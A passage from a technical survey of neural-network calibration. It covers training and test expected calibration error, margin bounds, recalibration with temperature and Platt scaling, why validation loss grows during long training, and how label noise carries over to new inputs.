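For the cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, $e^{-2}$ is 0.135, the bounds are 0.045 and 0.271, and the true value is 0.156. If every margin on a ten-class training set is at least 10, training ECE is at most about 0.0004. The two bounds differ by a factor of $K(K-1)$, which is 90 for CIFAR-10 and almost a million for ImageNet, so they are much better at describing how the ECE shrinks than how large it is.

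A model can have zero training ECE without having learned anything general. For example, a program could store the training images with their labels, give each stored label a probability of one, and answer "cat" with a probability of one for any image it has not stored. Its training ECE would be exactly zero. On new images from ten equally common classes, it would be right 10% of the time, so its test ECE would be 0.9.

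The upper margin bound holds on new data, but it is rarely useful there. A misclassified example has a negative margin, so it adds more than 1 to the sum in $Q$. With ten classes and a test error above 11%, the bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't restrict ECE, which cannot exceed 1.

### Before interpolation

Carrell and colleagues found that training ECE stays near zero throughout training, even while the network still makes mistakes on the training set. At that stage its accuracy varies from bin to bin, and nothing in the ECE formula forces confidence to match it. Błasiok and colleagues offer an explanation. A model is perfectly calibrated when no adjustment of its outputs can lower its expected loss, and they prove that a model is nearly calibrated if smooth adjustments can lower the loss only slightly.

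Take a two-class model that gives class 1 the probability $f$, and let $y$ be 1 for examples of class 1 and 0 for the others. A smooth adjustment replaces $f$ with $f + \eta(f)$, where $\eta$ may not change faster than $f$ itself. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in squared loss that any such adjustment achieves. To measure calibration, Błasiok and colleagues use the smooth calibration error, the largest possible average of $(y - f)\,\eta(f)$ over functions $\eta$ that are equally smooth and stay between −1 and 1. They show that

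$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\leq\; G \;\leq\; 2\,\text{smCE}$$

Suppose a model always predicts 0.8 for an event that happens 70% of the time. Setting $\eta = -1$ gives a smooth calibration error of 0.1. The best adjustment subtracts 0.1 from every prediction and lowers the squared loss from 0.22 to 0.21, so $G$ is 0.01, the square of the calibration error.

The left-hand inequality has a short proof. Let $\beta$ be the average of $(y-f)\,\eta(f)$ for some allowed $\eta$. Adding $\beta\,\eta(f)$ to each prediction changes the average squared loss by $-2\beta^2$ plus $\beta^2$ times the average of $\eta^2$. That average is at most 1, so the loss drops by at least $\beta^2$. If an adjusted prediction falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end lowers the loss further. A simple adjustment to the predictions can therefore always reduce a badly calibrated model's loss.

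For cross-entropy the adjustments act on the logit, and the result has a similar form. If these adjustments can lower the loss by at most 0.0002, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. The theorem holds for any distribution of examples, so it applies to the training set. After interpolation, the premise holds in the limit as the training loss approaches zero, because no adjustment can lower the loss by more than its current value.

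Before interpolation, the explanation depends on training having already made the easy reductions in loss. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a deep network could compute a smooth adjustment of its outputs with a few extra layers, so stochastic gradient descent would probably have found any adjustment that lowered the loss by the end of training. They call this conjecture informal and speculative. They do prove that minimising the loss plus a complexity penalty of strength $\lambda$ gives a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$, provided that the model family includes every adjusted version of its members and that an adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity. Logistic regression fails the first condition, since its logits are always linear in the inputs.

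The theorem also covers only two classes, although Błasiok and colleagues expect it to extend to more. And a small smooth calibration error does not guarantee a small ECE. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a model classifies every example correctly but always with a confidence of 0.5001. Its ECE is almost 0.5, but its smooth calibration error is only about 0.00005, because moving every output by 0.0001, to 0.5, would make it perfectly calibrated. The theorem permits this model too, because the smoothness condition allows an adjustment to double each output's distance from 0.5 but not to raise the confidence to 1.

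A model with no easy way left to reduce its training loss may still have easy ways to reduce its test loss. The image classifiers of the 2010s interpolated small datasets, so their training and test losses differed widely. Błasiok and colleagues argue that current models train on so much data that lowering one loss is practically the same as lowering the other. The clearest case is a language model trained in a single pass, because it computes the loss on each batch of text before it has trained on that text.

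### Training ECE and curvature

Training ECE does not always stay low. Morosini and colleagues trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked its calibration and its sharpness, the curvature of the training loss in its most curved direction. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable along a direction whose curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. Sharpness often rises during training until it reaches this limit, a regime called the edge of stability.

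With cross-entropy, training ECE and sharpness both started small, rose as the network approached the edge of stability, peaked at about the same time and then fell. ECE started low because an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1 and is right about 10% of the time. The fall at the end is expected because the margin bound forces it once the network classifies all training examples correctly. Morosini and colleagues consider the close match between ECE and sharpness well before that point to be the new finding.

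They repeated the experiment with five optimisers at four learning rates each. Besides gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW and Muon, they used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which at every step lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. These are the average correlations between ECE and sharpness over a training run, with their standard deviations across learning rates:

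| Optimiser | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| SGD | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| AdamW | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.15 ± 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 ± 0.26 | −0.10 ± 0.28 |
| SAM | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |

A kernel-based measure of calibration, which needs no bins, gave nearly the same values, and CIFAR-100 showed a similar pattern. On held-out images the correlation was even stronger for gradient descent, SGD and SAM, but it almost disappeared for AdamW and Muon. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because they compare successive points in the same run, and any two quantities that rise and then fall together will correlate strongly, whatever the reason.

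Results from three of the optimisers suggest that low curvature is not what makes a network calibrated on its training data. SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary training did, but its training ECE peaked at a similar height and fell more slowly. Muon and BulkSGD both had a much lower ECE peak and a faster decline without reaching flat regions. BulkSGD removes the part of each gradient that points along the most sharply curved directions. When it removed several directions, its sharpness rose into the thousands and its loss oscillated heavily.

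The margins are a better candidate, since they affect both sharpness and ECE. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the confidence. It drops from 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 to about 0.0001 at 0.9999. Morosini and colleagues prove that the sharpness of an interpolating network is at most a constant times $Q$, the same average that controls ECE, as long as the response of the logits to changes in the weights stays bounded. They do not claim that this condition holds in all deep networks. In homogeneous networks the response grows with the weights, but only as a power of $\ln t$, far more slowly than $Q$ shrinks.

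When the perceptron was trained with Muon, its ECE fell to nearly zero on the training images but remained high on held-out images. Morosini and colleagues link this gap to the unusually large margins that Muon produces on training images. They suspect that these margins shrink quickly when an image changes slightly, so they also designed a loss that penalises this fragility.

A second experiment used a deeper, convolutional network, ResNet-20, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with ordinary cross-entropy:

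| Optimiser | Training accuracy | Training ECE | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100.0% | 0.000 | 75.2% | 0.081 |
| AdamW | 100.0% | 0.000 | 80.7% | 0.061 |
| Muon | 99.5% | 0.003 | 80.3% | 0.065 |
| SAM | 100.0% | 0.006 | 85.0% | 0.020 |

SGD had a larger gap than Muon, so Muon is not exceptional here. SAM had the highest training ECE and by far the lowest test ECE. Choosing the network with the lowest training ECE would have given worse test calibration than picking one of the four at random. The networks were small and trained for only about 28 passes through the data, and Morosini and colleagues did not test language models.

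### Recalibrating on the training data

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by fitting one number, but fitting it on the training set can fail, even though examples are plentiful there. Suppose a two-class network classifies every training example correctly with a margin of 6 between its logits. On new examples its two logits differ by 4, and it is right 80% of the time.

| Temperature | Training loss | Loss on new data | ECE on new data |
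|---|---|---|---|
| 2.89 | 0.118 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.000006 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | about $10^{-26}$ | 8.00 | 0.20 |

Fitting the temperature on new data gives 2.89, which lowers the confidence to 80%. On the training data, every margin is positive, so lowering the temperature always reduces the loss, and the fit continues until the software stops or the loss rounds to zero. By then every prediction has a confidence of almost 100%, so the ECE on new data equals the error rate.

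With a few training mistakes, the fitted temperature would be finite but still not useful. The model that got 99 of 100 training examples right had its lowest loss at a confidence of 0.99, which matches its training accuracy but carries no information about its accuracy on new examples.

The practice of setting data aside for recalibration goes back at least to Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*. A support vector machine outputs a score $f$ that is not a probability. Platt first trained the machine and then turned its scores into probabilities with a sigmoid:

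$$P(y = 1 \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{Af + B}}$$

Temperature scaling with two classes is the special case $B = 0$ and $A = -1/T$, where $f$ is the difference between the logits. Training scores are a poor basis for fitting $A$ and $B$, because training a support vector machine gives many examples a score of exactly 1 or −1, which hardly any new example will have. Platt considered leaving out one example at a time, which takes a lot of computation, and two options that take less. One trains the support vector machine on 70% of the data and fits the sigmoid on the remaining 30%. The other splits the data into three parts, trains on two and fits on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used once for fitting.

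Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, point out that if a model scores every positive training example above every negative one, a sigmoid fitted to those scores becomes a step from 0 to 1. They also tested isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing function, and it produces the same step on such data. In their experiments they trained each model on 4,000 cases and calibrated it on 1,000 others. They do not consider the extra data a real drawback, since the same cases can also be used to choose the model's settings.

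Platt also softened the labels. With $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative examples, he fitted the sigmoid to targets of $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ instead of 1, and $1/(N_- + 2)$ instead of 0. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, prove that a finite best fit then always exists, even for separated data. But the fit is useless on an interpolated training set. If 25,000 positive examples all score 1 and 25,000 negative examples all score −1, the sigmoid reproduces the softened labels exactly and gives every example a confidence of 99.996%. Softening is a sensible precaution on a small held-out set. With ten positive examples, the positive target is 0.917, so ten correct answers in a row do not lead to certainty.

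The widely used Python library scikit-learn follows the same rule. According to the *Probability calibration* section of its user guide, a calibrator fitted on a classifier's training outputs gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1. By default, the library trains a separate copy of the classifier on each cross-validation split and fits a calibrator to that copy's predictions on the held-out examples. If the classifier is already trained, as a large network usually is, the user is responsible for supplying calibration data that was not used in training.

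## Calibration measured on held-out data

The growing confidence that perfects calibration on the training set also extends to held-out images. Larger weights enlarge the logits of every input, so a network that misclassifies 10% of new images becomes more confident in those errors too. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020) point out in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* that scaling up the logits after training accuracy reaches 100% eventually gives 100% confidence on test data as well, because almost every input has a single largest logit.

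### The limit of test ECE

Take one bin of test predictions with accuracy acc and average confidence conf. If the confidence were exactly 1, the gap would be 1 − acc, which is the bin's error rate. Using the actual confidence instead changes the gap by at most 1 − conf. The error rates of the bins, weighted by their size, add up to the test error, so

$$\big|\,\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{err}_{\text{test}}\,\big| \;\leq\; 1 - \text{mean confidence}$$

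The inequality holds for any choice of bins. If confidence tends to 1 on every test point, the right-hand side goes to zero and test ECE tends to the test error. Carrell and colleagues mention this limit in a footnote, for overparameterised networks trained indefinitely on cross-entropy. The inequality is useful well before the limit. For example, a network with a mean confidence of 0.99 and a test error of 8% has a test ECE between 7% and 9%.

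If the network is overconfident in every bin, test ECE equals the test error minus (1 − mean confidence), so it approaches the test error from below as mean confidence nears 1.

Suppose a two-class model classifies 1,000 test images. On 500 easy ones its logits differ by 4 and it gets 490 right, while on 500 hard ones they differ by 1 and it gets 365 right. Its test error is 14.5%, and multiplying the logits doesn't change that:

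| All logits multiplied by | Mean confidence | Test ECE | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.752 | 0.103 | 0.388 |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.002 | 0.341 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.085 | 0.414 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.142 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.145 | 1.750 |

At a multiplier of 0.5 the model is underconfident, so growing logits initially improve its calibration. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes more generally that growing margins do not by themselves imply poorer calibration, but they raise ECE when the model is already overconfident and its accuracy does not improve along with its confidence.

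In the linear theory, confidence tends to 1 on every input that is not on the limiting decision boundary, so the test ECE tends to the test error of the classifier given by the final weight direction. Test error can change during training because the direction of the weights is still changing. Weight decay keeps confidence below 1, which usually leaves the test ECE below the test error.

### Why validation loss grows like log t

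Test ECE can't exceed 1, but the loss on held-out data has no upper limit. In the linear theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the weights are $w(t) = \hat{w} \ln t + \rho(t)$, with $\rho(t)$ bounded on almost every dataset. Suppose that one validation example $x$ with label $y$ lies on the wrong side of the limiting boundary, so that $y\,\hat{w} \cdot x = -a$ for some positive $a$. Its margin is then

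$$m(t) = -a \ln t + y\,\rho(t) \cdot x$$

The logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ is always larger than $-m$, so the loss on this example is at least $a \ln t$ minus a constant. The loss is never negative, so the other validation examples can't offset this growth. A single example on the wrong side therefore makes the validation loss grow at least as fast as $\ln t$.

Examples on the right side have margins that grow like $b \ln t$ for some positive $b$, and their loss shrinks like $t^{-b}$. Over a validation set of $n_v$ examples, the average loss is eventually about

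$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(t) \approx \frac{\ln t}{n_v} \sum_{\text{wrong side}} a_i$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 validation examples lie on the wrong side, with an average $a_i$ of 0.4. The validation loss then rises by 0.02 for each unit of $\ln t$. Training a thousand times as long raises the validation loss by about 0.14, while the training loss falls to about a thousandth of its earlier value.

### A run of 4,000 epochs

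Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network, which their theorem for linear models does not cover. They trained it on CIFAR-10 using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a constant learning rate and no regularisation. The norm in the table below is the length of the last layer's weights.

| Epoch | Norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
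|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Training loss fell by a factor of more than 3,000 and validation loss more than doubled, yet by the end of training the network made over a quarter fewer mistakes on the validation images.

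The last two rows come closest to pure scaling. Training error was zero at both epochs and validation error barely changed, but the norm grew by 6% and the validation loss by 17%. If we treat the loss on correct answers as zero, dividing validation loss by validation error gives the average loss per mistake. This was 13.3 at epoch 4,000, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true class, and at most 4.2 at epoch 50.

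Validation loss started to rise before the network interpolated. At epoch 200 the network still misclassified 0.6% of its training images, but so few mistakes only limit its average confidence to roughly its training accuracy, 99.4%. Validation accuracy was 88.9%, so the network could already be substantially overconfident on validation images.

### How loss and error move apart

The error depends only on the sign of each margin, whereas the loss also depends on its size. Suppose a two-class model classifies 100 validation images, 88 of them correctly with a margin of 3 and 12 wrongly with a margin of −3. Its average loss is 0.41. After more training it gets 91 right with a margin of 12 and 9 wrong with a margin of −12. The error has fallen from 12% to 9%, but the loss has risen to 1.08. Each correct answer already had a loss of only 0.05, so extra confidence could reduce it very little,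 while the loss on each remaining mistake rose by about 9.

The two measures therefore lead to different stopping points. Soudry and colleagues advise watching the validation error, because a rising validation loss may only mean that the weights are getting larger. That is sensible if only the predicted class matters, but for anyone who uses the probabilities, the model is getting worse even as its error rate improves.

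Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Test loss and test error both dropped sharply at epoch 250, when they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value. Test loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They also fitted a temperature to the network during training, and the best-fitting temperature rose throughout, as we would expect if the logits were growing too large for the network's accuracy.

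In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, lowering the learning rate tenfold after epoch 150 and again after epoch 250. From epoch 150 on, the average test loss and the test ECE both rose markedly. To find which images caused the rise in loss, they averaged it separately over correctly and incorrectly classified test images. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The predicted probabilities also became more concentrated on a single class in both groups, so the network grew more certain of its wrong answers.

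A selection effect cannot explain why the total loss rose. If training corrects the mildest mistakes first, the average loss over the remaining mistakes rises even if none of them gets worse, but each corrected image lowers the total loss.

Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the network's growing confidence to its growing weights, but their direct evidence comes from one architecture on one dataset. The linear theory agrees with their explanation in detail, predicting that the loss rises like $\ln t$ on held-out examples the model gets wrong and shrinks on the rest.

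Morosini and colleagues also warn that many training logs record the gap between the two largest logits, whereas calibration depends on the margin measured from the correct class. The logged gap also grows on misclassified images, so it can look healthy while test ECE rises. Cross-entropy pushes up the margins of training examples, but nothing pushes up the margin of a test image that the network gets wrong. An optimiser such as Muon can therefore combine a training ECE near zero with a high test ECE.

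### Guo and colleagues' comparison of networks

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017), which made overconfidence a standard topic, compared many networks on held-out data. Some of its results follow, with ECE computed in 15 bins. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from the 1990s.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 15.57% | 3.02% |
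| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 4.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 26.45% | 10.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.31% | 5.48% |

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet makes far fewer mistakes than LeNet-5, but its ECE is more than three times as high. If it is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence is about 88.7%, compared with an accuracy of 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's ECE is three quarters of its test error, which is quite close to the limit. LeNet-5 on CIFAR-100 is far from it, with an ECE about a tenth of its test error.

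Guo and colleagues then varied one property of a network at a time. In these experiments:

- They made a ResNet with 64 filters per layer deeper, and test ECE on CIFAR-100 rose substantially.
- They kept the depth at 14 layers and added filters to each layer, and ECE again rose substantially. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.
- They added batch normalisation to a convolutional network with six layers. Its accuracy improved slightly and its calibration got worse.
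- They trained a 110-layer ResNet with different amounts of weight decay. Calibration kept improving as they added more, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" attributes poor calibration to confidence that keeps growing once a network fits almost all its training images, and that can grow further in a larger network. Its finding that less weight decay worsens calibration fits this explanation well. The finding also helps show when the problem arose, because the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of their predecessors.

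Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown what causes miscalibration, and network size clearly does not fully explain it. The deepest network in the table, ResNet-152, has a much lower ECE on ImageNet than ResNet-110 has on CIFAR-100, despite a similar error rate. The main reason is probably that ImageNet's much larger training set is harder to fit perfectly than the 45,000 images of CIFAR-100.

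### The calibration generalisation gap

Carrell and colleagues tried to replace the list of factors with a single one. They split test ECE in the way that learning theory splits test error:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \;\leq\; \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \big|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\big|$$

The inequality is true of any two numbers, so it has no content of its own. Its purpose is to separate a question about optimisation (how well calibrated is the network on its training data?) from a question about generalisation (how much does calibration change on new data?). They call the second term the calibration generalisation gap, and make an empirical claim about each term:

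1. In most supervised settings, networks trained with cross-entropy have a training ECE close to zero, whether or not they interpolate.
2. In most such settings, the calibration generalisation gap is no larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error.

If training ECE is small and the gap between training and test ECE is no larger than the ordinary generalisation gap, then test ECE is at most about equal to the generalisation gap. A network that does nearly as well on new data as on its training data must therefore be well calibrated. Carrell and colleagues use this to explain why more data, heavier augmentation and stronger regularisation tend to improve calibration, since all three shrink the generalisation gap.

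To test the claims, they needed to vary the amount of data without changing its source. CIFAR-10 is too small for that, so they used CIFAR-5m, which has five million synthetic training images produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled by a large classifier. In the main experiments, networks had to tell cars from trucks.

Each architecture was trained in two ways. In the overparameterised case, a network trained for 100 epochs on a fixed set of 10,000 images, which it could interpolate. In the underparameterised case, it trained for the same number of steps, but every image was new, so it made one pass over a million images. The architectures were ResNets, DenseNets, AlexNet, plain convolutional networks, MLP-Mixers (built from perceptrons alone) and a small vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Training used no data augmentation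 or pretraining, and all networks were tested on 10,000 held-out images.

The ViT trained on a fixed set went through these stages:

| Batch | Test error | Test ECE | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 608 | Still high, above 20% | Low, under 0.05 | Well matched to accuracy |
| 992 | Lower and still falling | Rising | Mostly 0.9 or more |
| 4,032 | Settled at its final value | Close to the test error | Nearly all in the top bin |

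For the network trained on repeated images, training error and training ECE fell throughout and were near zero at batch 4,032. Until about batch 500, it behaved much like the network trained on fresh images. After that, its test ECE rose while the other network's stayed low. The two differed mainly in whether images repeated, so this is good evidence that repeatedly fitting the same images causes the overconfidence, and that architecture or training length alone does not.

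At the end of training, test ECE had not quite reached the test error. Carrell and colleagues suggest that finite training time, a learning rate still above zero and binning may explain the difference.

They also trained overparameterised networks on sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Final test ECE rose almost linearly with final test error. The ECE of underparameterised networks stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. Ten-class versions of the experiments, with 25,000 images, gave similar results, and the second claim held for every architecture throughout training.

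Zhao, Chen and Oymak found the same effect of dataset size on CIFAR-100. With 50 training images per class instead of 500, a network became more overconfident, mostly because its accuracy dropped. They also proved that this can happen in a linear model. For some distribution of data, classifiers trained on $n$ and on $30n$ examples both become almost certain about every input, but only the one trained on more data is always right. The proof shows that the other has an error rate of at least $1/(20n)$, which is 0.05% for 100 examples. It therefore establishes the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size.

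### What the two claims leave open

Carrell and colleagues did not prove either claim. They state both informally because they could not yet specify which settings count as "most" or how small "close to zero" has to be, and they say that neither is universally true. The first claim is too strong if applied to all of training, because training ECE rose to a peak before it fell in the perceptrons that Morosini and colleagues trained on 5,000 images.

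The second claim cannot be proved without further assumptions. Suppose a two-class network gets 80% of images right on both the training and the test set, so the ordinary generalisation gap is zero. On each set it gives half the images a confidence of 1 and the other half 0.6. On the training set it gets all of the first half right and 60% of the second, so its training ECE is zero. On the test set it gets 80% of each half right, so its test ECE is 0.2. The definitions allow this, so the claim has to rest on how networks behave in practice.

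After interpolation, the claim almost has to hold. Training error is zero, so the ordinary generalisation gap equals the test error. If the network is overconfident in every test bin, its test ECE can't exceed the test error, and subtracting a smaller training ECE can only reduce the calibration gap. The limit therefore already predicts the straight-line relationship between final error and final ECE, so that relationship adds little support to the claim. The results from before interpolation are more informative.

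The bound can also be very loose. Morosini and colleagues measured four ResNet-20 runs at the best validation step. The calibration gap was about a third of the error gap for SGD, AdamW and Muon, and less than a tenth for SAM. A large generalisation gap therefore makes bad calibration possible but not inevitable, at least when training stops well short of the limit.

### Later measurements

Guo and colleagues reported that more accurate networks were worse calibrated, but this trend did not last long. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) evaluated 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The newest, including vision transformers and MLP-Mixers pretrained on very large datasets, were more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the networks of 2017.

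Within most families, the larger models had a higher calibration error and a lower classification error, but the differences between families were larger. Pretraining data did not explain those differences. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet-based model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE of the smallest model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. They suspect that architecture matters more, but they did not isolate which part of it does.

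In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) evaluated 117,702 trained networks, about 39,000 convolutional designs on each of three datasets. The designs that were best calibrated on CIFAR-10 were not reliably the best calibrated on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets contain the same kind of image. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the calibration ranking on CIFAR-10 was negatively correlated with the ranking on a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracy and ECE were strongly correlated among those 1,000 designs, but the correlation disappeared when they included the top 4,000. A result about depth or width on CIFAR-100 may therefore not carry over to another dataset.

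Unlike the overconfident ResNets of 2017, some recent image models are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this on ImageNet for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three model families with extensive pretraining and strong regularisation. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038.

Underconfident models can become better calibrated when the data change. On ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers collected later by the same procedure, accuracy drops more than confidence does. ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models but fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones, because the larger drop in accuracy partly cancelled their underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues did not identify which part of the newer training recipes causes the underconfidence.

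*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that all the base models it tested (language models with no further training after the initial stage) were well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning step by step. Its explanation is that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers usually care about the error rate, so they often continue training after the test loss has started to rise.

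## Noisy labels and overlapping classes

A 32-by-32-pixel photograph can be too blurred to tell a cat from a dog, and people who label large datasets make mistakes. In such cases, a good classifier would give each label its true probability. An interpolating network has to predict the label each training example was given, even if it is wrong, and its calibration on new inputs depends on how far the effect of wrong labels spreads.

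Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.8 for every input. A model that always gave class 1 a probability of 0.8 would be perfectly calibrated, with the lowest possible cross-entropy, 0.500. An interpolating network has to predict 0 for the fifth of its training examples labelled 0. If it behaves the same way on new inputs, it predicts 1 for 80% of them and 0 for the rest, with no relation to their actual labels. The prediction is correct when it and the label are both 1 or both 0, so the accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the network's confidence is close to 1, its test ECE is about 0.32.

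If the network's two logits always differ by 10, a temperature of 13.3 lowers every confidence to 0.68. The cross-entropy falls from 3.20 to 0.627, which is well above 0.500. The ECE drops to zero, but only because two errors cancel. The network is right 80% of the time when it predicts 1 and 20% of the time when it predicts 0, and both kinds of prediction fall in the same bin.

Platt's sigmoid has an extra constant, so it could repair this particular model by giving class 1 a probability of 0.8 everywhere. It could not fully repair the model if the noise were symmetric. Suppose that half of all inputs have the label 1 with probability 0.8, and the other half have the label 0 with probability 0.8. A network that reproduces the noise is right 68% of the time whichever class it predicts. No adjustment of its outputs can lower the loss below 0.627, because the outputs are no longer enough to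 tell which half an input came from. This is 0.126 above the lowest possible loss, and the difference is part of the refinement error, the loss that remains after the best recalibration.

### Reproducing the noise on new inputs

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020, *Distributional Generalization*) tested whether real networks behave like this. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images into "animal" and "object", labelled about 30% of the training cats as objects, and trained a wide ResNet until it fitted every label. On test images, the network classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects and most of the other animals correctly, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats. A classifier that always chose the more probable label would have classified every cat as an animal.

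In another experiment they relabelled images of one class as another with probability $p$, which they varied between 0 and 1. The most accurate possible classifier would switch from the first label to the second at $p = 0.5$, but the share of test images that the network assigned to the second class rose roughly in proportion to $p$. Networks also reproduced a more complicated pattern, in which images in each class kept their label with 50% probability and took one of two other labels with probabilities of 20% and 30%.

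The networks therefore behave almost as if they drew each prediction at random from the true label probabilities. The prediction for a training image equals its label, but the prediction for a test image resembles a second, independent draw. This is why accuracy in the example drops from 100% to 68% even though the network predicts class 1 equally often on both sets.

Nakkiran and Bansal propose that, for any grouping of inputs that the same kind of network could learn from the same number of examples, the mix of predicted labels within each group should match the mix of actual labels. This also seems to hold without added noise. AlexNet got only 56.5% of ImageNet test images right but could tell dogs from other things 98.4% of the time. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs in ImageNet, and AlexNet predicted "terrier" for 20.9% of the dogs, although it often applied the label to the wrong dogs.

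Nakkiran and Bansal prove the rule for one interpolating method, the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. The example most similar to a new cat is usually another cat, so if 30% of the training cats are mislabelled, about 30% of new cats will be too. The proof assumes that the training example nearest to a random input is distributed almost like a random input. For neural networks, the rule remains a conjecture, and they do not specify exactly which networks and datasets it covers.

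The result of the cat experiment did not hold for two models. A perceptron, which cannot reliably tell cats from dogs, did not confine the errors to cats. A ResNet that stopped training early had not fitted the wrong labels and did not reproduce them. All the experiments used only predicted classes, not probabilities, so they explain the errors but not the confidence in them, which comes from the growth of the logits after interpolation.

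Training that restricts the influence of each example limits this gap between training and test behaviour. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if replacing one training example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most $\delta$, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the error, differs by at most $\delta$ between training and new data. The paper extends this result to calibration. With $\delta = 0.05$, a network could not interpolate random labels for ten classes, because its training error would have to be at least 85%. Differential privacy, a guarantee designed to protect personal data, provides such a limit. It gives a $\delta$ of 0.05 at a strict privacy setting of 0.1, but 0.46 at a setting of 1, which is a much weaker limit.

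### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by their test error as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, catastrophic if the method ends up no better than random guessing, and tempered if the error settles in between. In the example with 80% of labels equal to 1, each case leaves a different amount for a temperature to repair:

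| Overfitting | Accuracy | Test ECE at confidence 1 | Loss after the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 80% | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| Tempered, noise fully reproduced | 68% | 0.32 | 0.627 |
| Catastrophic | 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 |

A benign interpolating network is still badly overconfident. In this example, a single temperature fully corrects this overconfidence because the network predicts 1 for almost every new input.

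To find out which case applies to neural networks, Mallinar and colleagues trained wide ResNets to tell the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles. They used 5,000 to 40,000 training images, flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels, and measured the error on correctly labelled test images. Test error rose with label noise, and the effect persisted as the training set grew. Interpolating networks also showed tempered overfitting on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, a small perceptron trained on slightly noisy labels did not give that answer everywhere.

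Test error depended on the length of training. A perceptron trained on noisy MNIST labels for one epoch approached zero test error as the dataset grew, but the same perceptron trained to interpolation did not. ResNets on SVHN behaved the same way.

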